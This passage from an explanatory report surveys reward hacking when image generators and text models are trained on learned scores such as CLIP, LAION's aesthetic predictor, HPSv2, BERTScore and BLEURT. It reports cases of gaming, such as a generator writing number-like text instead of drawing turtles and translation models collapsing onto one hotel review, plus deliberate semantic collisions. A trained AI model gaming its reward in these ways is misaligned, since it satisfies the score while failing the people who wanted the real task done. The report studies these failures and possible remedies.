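An optimiser can also raise the score with visible features, such as written text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many individual neurons in CLIP respond to a concept in any form, including its written name. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Forcing this neuron to fire made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Adding a handwritten note to a photograph also often made CLIP misclassify it.

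Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect on 99 encoders. They used 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The encoder's answer was whichever label, the object's name or the written word, had the higher cosine similarity with the image. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the version behind the sunglasses example, was right 99% of the time with the words covered up. With the words visible, it was right 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers added the words digitally instead, accuracy fell to 27%.

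Newer encoders handle this better. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across all 99 encoders, but one SigLIP model still got 81% right with the handwritten notes. Training data also makes a large difference. Models with the same design but different training data ranged from 68% to 92%.

Lettering can earn much of the reward, which is a problem for a designer who wanted a picture of a taxi. It is arguably not a defect in CLIP, though. A photograph of a clock beside the word "taxi" does have something to do with taxis, and CLIP learned from image-caption pairs on the internet, where a caption often repeats the words in its picture.

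An optimiser can raise an image's CLIP score by writing the caption in the image, even when it isn't directed to. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made images by maximising CLIP scores and had to prevent this. They subtracted the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of 0.3 or 0.6.

### Order, number and position

CLIP scores reflect which objects are in a picture fairly well. Hessel and colleagues tested this on FOIL, an existing dataset that pairs correct captions with copies in which one noun phrase has been swapped, for example "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87% of the time, compared with roughly 92% for people on a similar task. The scores reflect how the objects are arranged much less well.

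The best-known test of this is Winoground. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, so only word order determines which caption matches which picture. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP-type models do only slightly better than chance on it.

Extra training can raise scores on tests of this kind. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9% on a word-order test, 14.4% on relations between objects and 5.8% on attaching the right attribute to the right object. There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. First, *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that many such methods train on MS-COCO, a photo collection that also supplies images and captions for some popular tests.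 Second, the word-order and relation tests keep the picture fixed and change the caption, whereas an image reward has to tell a right picture from a wrong one for the same caption.

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tests both directions. It uses 80 realistic scenes, each with about 22 edited versions that differ in one respect, such as a red tin turned blue, a changed number of objects or two objects that trade places. For each pair of pictures, an encoder scores all four combinations of picture and caption, and it passes if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass one time in six. None of the 22 encoders tested did better than chance, and some did worse.

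Many of those encoders do well on older tests. Delisle and Perona think this is because the two pictures in those tests differ so much that an encoder can succeed by responding to the overall scene. The pictures differ in 97% of their pixels on average, compared with 8% in CompoSET.

A mild bias can push an encoder below chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red-tin picture scores 0.300 with "a red tin" and 0.280 with "a blue tin", while the blue-tin picture scores 0.295 and 0.285. Each caption scores higher with the right picture, but the encoder fails the test because the blue-tin picture scores higher with the red caption. A reward with a fixed caption could still use this encoder in principle, so the test is somewhat stricter than a reward requires. But getting the colour right would add only 0.005 to the reward, whereas the optimiser in the sunglasses example gained 0.133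 without fulfilling the request, so an optimiser would have little incentive to correct the tin's colour.

### The same score, searched differently

All this might suggest that a CLIP score contains too little information to lead anyone to a good picture. Fort and Whitaker showed otherwise. They kept the objective, cosine similarity with a caption, and used ordinary frozen CLIP models. What they changed was how the optimiser represents the picture:

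picture = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r enlarge(P_r) )

P_1 is a single colour for the whole image, P_7 is a 7 × 7 grid of colours, and so on up to P_224, which has full detail. The method enlarges every component to 224 × 224 and adds them up, and the tanh keeps the pixel values within the valid range. Each step adjusts all the components at once. After 100 steps, the method had produced recognisable images of volcanoes, city skylines and national flags, although no part of the system had been trained to generate images.

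The new representation changes which pictures the optimiser reaches first, though it can still produce any picture, since P_224 alone can. One value in P_7 controls a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of 1,024 pixel gradients. If these are equal, each pixel in the patch moves about 1,024 times as far through P_7 as through P_224. If they alternate in sign, as in a fine checkerboard, they cancel and the P_7 value doesn't change. Broad shapes therefore grow quickly and fine textures grow slowly. This is a simplified account, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works.

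They also tested the method with parts removed. Optimising pixels directly gave the familiar noise. Scoring shifted and noisy copies with three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the multiple resolutions gave a natural-looking one. The encoders and the objective were the same in the last two tests, so the difference is good evidence that the search itself causes much of the noise that people blame on the encoder. The embedding also clearly holds plenty of information, because the method recovered the main objects, layout and colours of an existing picture from its embedding of only 512 numbers.

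The evidence consists mostly of example pictures, with no ratings by independent viewers and no count of failures. Quality varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models made poor generators for no obvious reason.

Croce and colleagues changed the encoder, and their robust version of CLIP produced recognisable content from a grey image. Fort and Whitaker changed only the search. With their approach, noise images that score highly still exist, but the optimiser doesn't reach them. Restricting a search to a generator's output doesn't always keep the optimiser away from bad images that score highly, as BigGAN's dog and the CLIPMasterPrints found through a decoder show. *FuseDream* and *Direct Ascent Synthesis* both got better results by keeping patterns tuned to individual pixels from raising the score or by making them slow to build.

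A better search also can't make up for a distinction that the score lacks. A picture of four cups looks as natural as a picture of three, so if CLIP scores them alike, no choice of resolutions will favour the right one. Fort and Whitaker ran into faults of this sort. Their optimiser tended to stack several images on top of one another, so they subtracted similarity to "multiple exposure" as well as to the phrase that suppressed lettering.

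## Image generators trained on aesthetic predictors

Training an image generator on a flawed score changes the generator's weights, so the flaw can affect every picture it makes afterwards, including pictures for prompts not used in training, whereas optimising a single picture against the same score spoils only that picture. Much of the early evidence comes from generators trained on LAION's aesthetic predictor.

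### What the predictor measures

LAION built the predictor to pick attractive pictures out of its web datasets. LAION fitted small models to people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image". The first was a linear model fitted to 5,000 ratings from EleutherAI's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, a collection of AI-generated pictures that users had rated. The finished collection holds more than 176,000 ratings, which is probably why Black and colleagues give that figure for the predictor's training data. Clark and colleagues describe the predictor as a feedforward network trained on several sources, so papers that report a LAION aesthetic score may not all use the same model.

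The linear version of the predictor computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a picture's CLIP embedding and does not use the prompt. A beautiful painting of a wolf therefore gets the same reward whether the user asked for a wolf or a teapot.

The weights also reflect the tastes of the people who rated the pictures. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) audited the predictor, which developers still use widely to filter training data and grade generated images. Filtering a dataset of about 1.2 billion images by predicted beauty disproportionately kept pictures whose captions mention women and dropped those whose captions mention men. A generator trained on this score could in principle raise it by changing what a picture shows as well as how well it is made.

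### Denoising steps as actions

Black and colleagues called their training method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. It makes use of the randomness in denoising. At each step, the generator computes a proposal μ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds some random noise ε, scaled by σ:

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, c, t) + σ_t ε

Since the noise could have come out differently, each step is a random choice with a known probability, and reinforcement learning can treat it as an action. The update formula earlier in the report needs the gradient of the log of this probability. For noise of this kind it is

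∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = ∇μ · (x_{t−1} − μ) / σ_t²

The difference x_{t−1} − μ is the random noise the sampler added. Training moves the proposal in the direction of that noise if the finished picture scores well, and in the opposite direction if it scores badly.

DDPO scores each picture relative to others for the same prompt, by subtracting the prompt's running average from the picture's score and dividing by the prompt's standard deviation. Suppose pictures for "wolf" average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A picture scoring 6.6 then counts as +2 and one scoring 5.7 as −1. This keeps prompts with generally high scores from dominating, but the reward still measures only how beautiful a picture is, not whether it matches the prompt.

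All 50 denoising steps used to make a picture receive the same score, although some may have made the picture worse. The method has to average over many pictures to find out which steps help, so it generates 256 per round, which makes it slow. In corrected figures that Black and colleagues gave Clark and colleagues, the average aesthetic score reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures.

The training prompts were the names of 45 common animals. As the aesthetic score rose, Stable Diffusion's outputs changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, and the same style appeared when it was prompted with other animals or household objects. The raters behind the score liked this kind of image, so the generator had learned what the score measures, though someone who wanted a photograph of a wolf would still consider the result a failure.

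### Passing the gradient back

Clark and colleagues' Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT) passes the score's gradient back to the generator's weights, so it doesn't need trial and error to find which noise raises the score. The gradient at the pixels is the same one an adversarial attack on the predictor would follow. The prompt affects the result only through the image generated from it.

Sending the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps worked badly because the gradient could grow enormously. For aesthetic training, results got worse as the number of steps it passed through rose beyond 10. Sending the gradient through only the last step still affects the whole process, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues had to apply the new weights for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps before the pictures changed substantially.

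### One picture for every prompt

When Clark and colleagues trained image generators on an aesthetic reward, the outputs collapsed into near-copies of one picture. They took this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this and proves that maximising the expected reward leads to collapse onto a few pictures, whatever the reward is.

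A generator's expected reward is the average of its pictures' scores, weighted by how often it makes each one, so variety reduces expected reward even when the scores differ only slightly. If one picture scores 7.0 and another 6.9, a generator that alternates between them averages 6.95, while one that makes only the first averages 7.0.

This also explains why two attempted remedies failed. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the aesthetic classifier's units during training, hoping that no single picture would always score highest. The collapse still happened, because averaging over the random choices produces another reward function with its own highest-scoring picture. They also tried rewarding differences between pictures in the same batch. Giving this term a large weight restored variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and the pictures could become overly stylised.

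Both explanations seem partly right. Maximising an average explains why all the wolves look alike. Wolves and camels can converge on the same picture because the reward ignores the prompt, so a single picture scores highest for every prompt. A reward that takes the prompt into account should still produce wolves when the prompt asks for them, even if they all look alike.

Published examples often come from models saved before the collapse. Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model saved before it began to deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early avoids the collapse without removing its causes.

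### Scores that include the prompt

Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2 or HPS) takes the prompt into account. It uses a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between two pictures generated from the same prompt. The score is still a similarity between the embeddings of a prompt and a picture, but the tuning has shifted the embeddings towards what people prefer. PickScore starts from the same version of CLIP, but is tuned on choices that people made while generating pictures in a web app. ImageReward, another preference model, builds on a related encoder called BLIP.

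Rewards that take the prompt into account can improve the content of the images. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, then asked for "a raccoon washing dishes". The original model got this right less than half the time, and the trained one almost always did. This may be partly because PickScore and HPSv2 are tuned on human preferences. When Clark and colleagues trained on ordinary CLIP similarity instead, the score rose but the pictures deteriorated after many steps.

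A reward that includes the prompt still relies on a network to measure how well the image matches it, and the policy can exploit that network's mistakes. Black and colleagues built such a reward by using LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe each picture, and BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, to compare the description with the prompt. With this reward, the generator learned to produce some unusual scenes, such as a dolphin riding a bike. The original model had never produced that scene, and the generator improved at it because what it learned from other prompts transferred.

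This reward failed at counting. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, which was evidently easier than drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA scored the lettering as if it were the requested number of turtles, much as CLIP confuses objects with written labels, so the generator earned its reward without drawing six turtles.

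### Exaggerated style

A picture can match its prompt and still have too much of a quality that people like in moderation. The aesthetic predictor can reward this excess because its score is a weighted sum of the embedding's components. Suppose that moving an embedding some distance in the "painterly" direction raises the predicted rating by 0.5, and that people's ratings rise by the same amount. Moving it twice as far raises the prediction by 1.0, whether or not people's ratings keep pace. The prediction keeps rising in that direction, limited only by which embeddings real images can produce.

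The preference models also reward particular styles. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. The model trained on the mixture of rewards sometimes produced elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Liang and colleagues report that generators trained on preference rewards often come to repeat the same colours, styles and layouts.

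Scores from Clark and colleagues show roughly how much of the gain from training is specific to one reward. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average HPSv2 score of 0.270 before training and 0.354 after training on HPSv2. Training on PickScore with the same method raised HPSv2 only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. If both scores measured the same general quality, more of the gain should have carried over. The comparison doesn't show whether the gap comes from exploitation or from a harmless difference in what the two models reward, but a gain on one preference model that mostly disappears on another is weak evidence of better pictures.

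### Artefacts that the reward misses

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for training Janus-Pro, which generates a picture token by token, as a language model generates text. Training lasted about 3,000 reinforcement learning steps. One run used HPS as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt. Another used ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Another combined HPS with the object detector.

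Training on a single reward mostly raised that reward's score and the scores of similar measures. In the HPS run, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt fell. The run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM raised object scores but lowered preference and aesthetic scores. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, even the one trained on HPS, a closely related measure.

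The images were consistent with the scores. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed unnatural. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of a widely used reinforcement learning method, also lists oversaturated colours and visible artefacts as signs that generation quality is falling late in training while the reward keeps rising.

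Hong and colleagues found structural artefacts in every run, whichever reward they used. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, people had duplicate limbs, and one human body merged with a bear's head. Unlike exaggerated colour, these defects don't need to raise the reward to persist. If the reward is about the same with and without a defect, nothing in training removes it.

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures to check whether the rewards detect such defects. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators found visible artefacts in only one. A useful reward should score the clean picture higher.

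| Reward tested by Hong and colleagues | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Accuracy, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 80% |

Random guessing would pick the clean picture about 101 times, give or take 7, so HPS is no better than chance at this task. The aesthetic predictor picked it 17 fewer times than chance would, which is unlikely to be luck, so it mildly favoured the defective pictures on these pairs. The detector and ORM gave most pairs equal scores because they check whether the right objects are present, and a defective object such as a bent racket is still recognisable.

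### An added reward for clean pictures

ArtifactReward, in the table's last row, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text, whether a picture contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic search used about 200 labelled pictures to rewrite the question, without retraining the model, until the answers separated clean pictures from defective ones. The final version lists defects to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic style. The 80% figure would be inflated if those 200 pictures overlap with the 202 test pairs.

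Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added, using the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. They graded the results on WISE, a test in which the language model GPT-4o rates each picture's agreement with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Janus-Pro version and reward | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
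| 1 billion, no reward training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion, HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, no reward training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward to the smaller model's HPS run raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The drop seems acceptable, since the model started at 0.38. Hong and colleagues attribute it to less exaggerated colour. That explanation fits the smaller model's detector and ORM runs, where adding ArtifactReward didn't lower the aesthetic score.

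In the rows without ArtifactReward, training the smaller model on HPS alone improved all three ratings, so by these ratings it would not count as reward hacking under the strict definition, which requires the policy to end up worse than it started. In the larger model, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 while aesthetic quality rose, so that would count as reward hacking if realism is the goal. A weak generator may have more room for real improvement before exploitation outweighs it.

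GPT-4o supplied all these ratings, and human ratings of the same pictures would be stronger evidence. ArtifactReward is also a proxy. It got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, and a policy that trains on it for long enough may find more pictures that it scores wrongly.

### Do direct gradients make exploitation faster?

DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, so it could also collapse much sooner. It is less clear whether DRaFT does more damage for the same gain in reward. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) states that gradient methods carry a higher risk of reward hacking. The direct comparisons also suggest this, but they have gaps.

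Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts. They compared their own reinforcement learning method with two gradient methods, DRaFT and the older ReFL, which scores the generator's one-step prediction of the finished picture. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.170 to 0.818 with DRaFT and 0.845 with reinforcement learning. At these similar rewards, the LAION aesthetic score, which neither run trained on, fell from 5.783 to 5.645 with DRaFT but rose to 5.918 with reinforcement learning. ReFL raised ImageReward to 1.290, but people ranked it fourth of five methods, with DRaFT third and reinforcement learning first. Both gradient methods often produced over-detailed pictures with fine noise.

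These results are not strong evidence, because the runs differed in more than how they used the reward. Zhang and colleagues also kept training their reinforcement learning model on ordinary captioned images, specifically to prevent over-optimisation, and this may account for some or all of its advantage. The 200-fold speed difference also depends on the set-up. In their runs, reinforcement learning converged in about 1,000 steps and DRaFT in about 4,000, though DRaFT still finished sooner, in 8.4 hours against 12.1.

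*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with direct-gradient training, using the same reward, starting weights and budget for both. Each method trained a generator that takes few denoising steps to imitate one that takes many, and the reward was the similarity between embeddings of the two generators' pictures. The paper measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Stable Diffusion with five steps had an FID of 31.45 before training. With CLIP as the encoder, reinforcement learning lowered it to 27.42, while direct-gradient training left it at 31.82. With a reward that combined four networks, the figures were 26.36 and 29.56. Reinforcement learning also did better on a second generator, which makes 64-pixel images, but the gaps were not much larger than the variation between repeated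 runs.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues' explanation is that a direct method follows the encoder's gradient exactly, including directions that raise the score without improving the picture. Instead of computing that gradient, reinforcement learning compares the scores of noisy attempts, which smooths out the finest patterns, and it limits the size of each update. In theory, though, both methods estimate the same gradient on average when they use the same random denoising process. Their estimates differed in this experiment because the direct method denoised without added noise and passed the gradient through only part of the process. FID also can't show whether the direct method exploited the encoder or just learned too little from a small budget.

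Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for exploitation directly. During a DRaFT run on HPSv2, they measured how far the reward dropped when they changed each picture slightly in the direction that lowered it most. A large drop means that the score depends on fine details. The larger the drop, the lower the pictures scored on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. One would expect this if training exploited adversarial directions. But both quantities change during training, which alone can produce a strong correlation. The experiment also had no reinforcement learning run for comparison.

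Reinforcement learning also leads to exploitation even when it doesn't use the reward's gradient, as the turtles and the collapse of Janus-Pro show. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with four prompts, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures, although they described the problem as neither severe nor unreasonably fast. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found artefacts when they continued reinforcement learning past the planned budget.

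Direct gradients therefore probably lead to exploitation sooner, because they raise the reward sooner. Some evidence suggests that they also do more damage at a given reward, but a fair test would require using the same denoising process and safeguards for both methods, stopping them at equal reward, and having people judge which pictures are better.

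## Semantic similarity as a reward for text

A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a reward that requires an exact match with a reference answer gives most correct answers no credit. Designers use semantic similarity to credit any answer that means the same as the reference. A network processes both texts, and its activations determine the score. A person or a stronger model writes the reference, unlike in methods that reward text for reconstructing a model's activations.

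### Three ways to compare texts

The simplest reward is the cosine similarity between one embedding of the policy's text y and one of the reference y*. An embedding has the same number of dimensions whether the text is a phrase or a full page, so it has to leave out more of a page.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept a separate embedding for every token. The embeddings come from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and each one depends on the surrounding words. The method matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. With the embeddings scaled to length 1, a reference with tokens x_i and a candidate with tokens y_j get these scores:

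recall: R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

precision: P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall measures how much of the reference the candidate covers, and precision measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. F1 is high only when both are high. Black and colleagues used this score to compare image descriptions with prompts.

BERTScore was a response to BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

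Learned metrics predict a human rating directly. The best-known one is *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), which uses BERT to encode the reference and the candidate together as one vector v. The score is a linear function of v, W·v + b. Sellam and colleagues first trained BERT on about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia sentences, which they made by dropping words, replacing words, or translating sentences into another language and back. They then trained BERT and the linear layer on human ratings of translations.

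The main argument for such scores is that they agree with human ratings better than counts of matching words do. On translations into English from a 2017 competition, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.818 for BLEURT, 0.768 for the best version of BERTScore, and 0.475 for BLEU. But the systems in that competition had not trained on BLEURT, so we can't tell from these results how well it would agree with human ratings when used as a reward. Sellam and colleagues wrote that fully learned metrics can fit human ratings closely, while metrics with handwritten matching rules, such as BERTScore, are more robust to unfamiliar text.

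### How extra words raise the score

If adding a word to an answer leaves the embeddings of its other words unchanged, recall cannot fall, because each maximum in the recall formula is then taken over the same candidate tokens plus one more.

If the words of a three-word reference have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in a two-word answer, recall is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70. If the answer's words have best matches of 0.9 and 0.8 in the reference, precision is 0.85 and F1 is 0.77. Adding a word to the answer that matches the third reference word at 0.8 raises recall to 0.83 and lowers precision to 0.83, so F1 rises to 0.83.

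That may be a real improvement if the answer was missing something. But under the same assumption, the added word raises the score by the same amount wherever it appears, even if the sentence no longer makes sense.

Precision limits this kind of padding. If the next added word has a best match of only 0.3, recall stays at 0.83 while precision drops to 0.70, and F1 falls to 0.76. But adding a second copy of the word that matches at 0.9 instead raises precision to 0.85 and F1 to 0.84, because any number of words in the answer can match the same reference word. BLEU prevents this by letting each phrase in the reference count only once.

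With real BERT embeddings, adding a word changes the embeddings of the others, so it can lower recall. The calculation still suggests that rewarding recall alone gives a policy little incentive to stop writing, and that rewarding F1 encourages it to repeat whatever already matches well.

### One translation for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested metrics by using them as rewards to train translation models. They started with models already trained on human translations. For each source sentence, the model generated 12 translations, a metric scored them against the human reference, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. They repeated this with several metrics and six language directions.

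The table shows how four scores changed in the English-to-German runs by the time the rewarded metric peaked. COMET is another learned metric, which also reads the source sentence. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric that Yan and colleagues used as the reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
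|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT had mostly stopped translating. Given 3,003 different English sentences, it produced one German sentence 689 times and a nearly identical one 386 times, together 36% of its output. The sentence is a rambling hotel review that praises the location and the staff and contains a made-up word meaning roughly "help-helpful". BLEURT gave it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." It is the text equivalent of the CLIPMasterPrints, images that score highly with many unrelated captions, although it emerged without anyone searching for it.

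Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English-German training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalize these sentences because its own training data came from similar sources. This is plausible, but they only inspected the data and did not retrain without the reviews. The failure also depended on the language direction. When models trained on BLEURT translated into English, COMET rose and the other metrics held steady.

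Training on BARTScore lowered the other scores in every translation direction. In German-to-English translation, the most common outputs were long strings of "Mallorca!". When Yan and colleagues used only the recall half of BARTScore, which measures how probable the reference is given the translation, the model learned fixed endings it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

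BERTScore showed little sign of being exploited in this experiment. It rose by less than 1% and the other metrics stayed stable, probably because the 12 proposed translations rarely included one that exploited it. A wider search might have found one.

Adding BERTScore to the BLEURT reward also eliminated the hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the output by its entropy. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so almost none repeated. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, the same as if the model had used only 96 sentences equally often. Training on both metrics brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits.

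Yan and colleagues checked the results independently by comparing other metrics and inspecting the translations. The metrics alone can't always show whether the model is exploiting its reward. In the COMET run, BLEU fell by 15%, which they took as a sign that the model was keeping the meaning but choosing different words. Without human ratings, mild exploitation can't be ruled out. They point out that a flaw shared by all the metrics would go unnoticed, and they found that metrics built on the same pretrained network tend to agree.

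### Unrelated text that scores as a paraphrase

The translation models produced their universal sentences by accident, but in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) deliberately searched for "semantic collisions", unrelated texts that a network scores as similar. They had full access to each network, and they excluded words related to the target text so that any high similarity score would be wrong.

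In a test on pairs of questions from the website Quora, a network classified the collisions as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. Most of them were word salad. Their average score was 0.98, while real paraphrases averaged 0.90, so a policy that maximised this score would produce the nonsense rather than real paraphrases. Inserting a collision into an irrelevant news article moved half of the articles from around 1,000th place in a search ranking into the top ten. A summarising network almost always selected the inserted collision as the article's most important sentence.

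A language model that measures how natural a text is can filter out word salad. But Song and colleagues also searched for collisions that read more naturally, and 89% of these still passed as paraphrases of the Quora questions. On another dataset, a filter strict enough to catch 90% of the natural-sounding collisions would have thrown out 95% of the real sentences.

Checking the collisions with a different network worked much better. BERTScore gave the word-salad collisions for the Quora questions an average score of −0.17, compared with 0.68 for the real paraphrases. In another test, 64.5% of the collisions found on one fine-tuned BERT also fooled a second BERT fine-tuned with a different random seed, but none fooled RoBERTa, which was pretrained separately. Nguyen and colleagues found a less sharp divide for images, where some fooling images also fooled networks with different designs.

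A score from an unrelated network is therefore an easy way to check a trained policy. Such a network is less certain to make a safer reward, because Song and colleagues didn't search for collisions against BERTScore itself.

### Negation, numbers and names

Policies can also get a high score for an answer that is on topic but wrong. Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe" and the answer is "the drug is not safe". If adding "not" doesn't change the embeddings of the shared words, BERTScore recall is 1. If the closest match to "not" has a similarity of 0.5, precision is (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.90 and F1 is 0.95. A correct paraphrase in different words could easily score lower.

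Adding "not" changes both BERT's embeddings and embeddings of whole texts, but often not by enough. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that sentence pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. The paraphrase should have scored much higher than the negation, but with most of the general-purpose encoders it did not.

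The same thing happened with a reference answer in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025). The answer's negation was more similar to it than any other text in the comparison except the conclusion written by a language model. These last two results are single examples, though they agree.

Numbers cause similar trouble. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used text encoders on synthetic financial sentences, where a market share that grows by 2% is very different from one that grows by 20%, and found that the encoders generally struggled to capture such details. Yan and colleagues cite a 2022 case study by Amrhein and Sennrich that found COMET insensitive to both numbers and named entities.

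An embedding may encode negation even when the similarity score fails to reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied the text encoders of models that, like CLIP, compare images with captions. Putting "not" before a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. The paper concludes that the encoder encodes negation but the comparison between embeddings loses it. If that also holds for encoders that compare text with text, a trained readout could detect a "not" that cosine similarity misses. Another approach is to retrain the encoder, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does with contrasting sentences written by a large language model.

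When a similarity score is insensitive to an error, using it as a reward does harm mostly by leaving that error uncorrected. A wrong "not" can survive training because it barely changes the score, and bent tennis rackets survived in generated images for the same reason.

### Training runs with little outside checking

Sentence similarity has served as a reward since at least 2019. In *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, O'Neill and Bollegala (2019) trained a model to caption images using rewards from networks trained to score how similar two sentences are. Their model beat one trained on BLEU by 6.97 points on one measure and 10.48 on another. Both measures compute similarity from word embeddings, so they would probably miss many of the errors that the reward missed.

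More recent work has replaced the human reference with the answer of a stronger model. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, published in December 2025, trained two versions of GPT-2, a small and by then very old language model, to imitate GPT-4o mini. The reward was

r = max(0, cos(f(y), f(y*)))^α

where y* is the stronger model's answer and an α above 1 increases the advantage of close matches. There were five tasks: mixing colours, giving antonyms, sorting words into categories, copying a text exactly, and turning a positive sentence into a negative one. A second set of runs used an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Those runs stayed near zero on every task, because GPT-2 almost never produced an exactly correct answer and so had nothing to learn from. With the similarity reward, the score rose on all five.

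These results are good evidence that a graded reward can get training started, but poor evidence that GPT-2 learned the tasks. Plashchinsky reports the reward, the variety of the outputs and the size of the policy updates, but no independent measure of quality. The checker used for the right-or-wrong reward could have provided one by counting the correct answers in both sets of runs.

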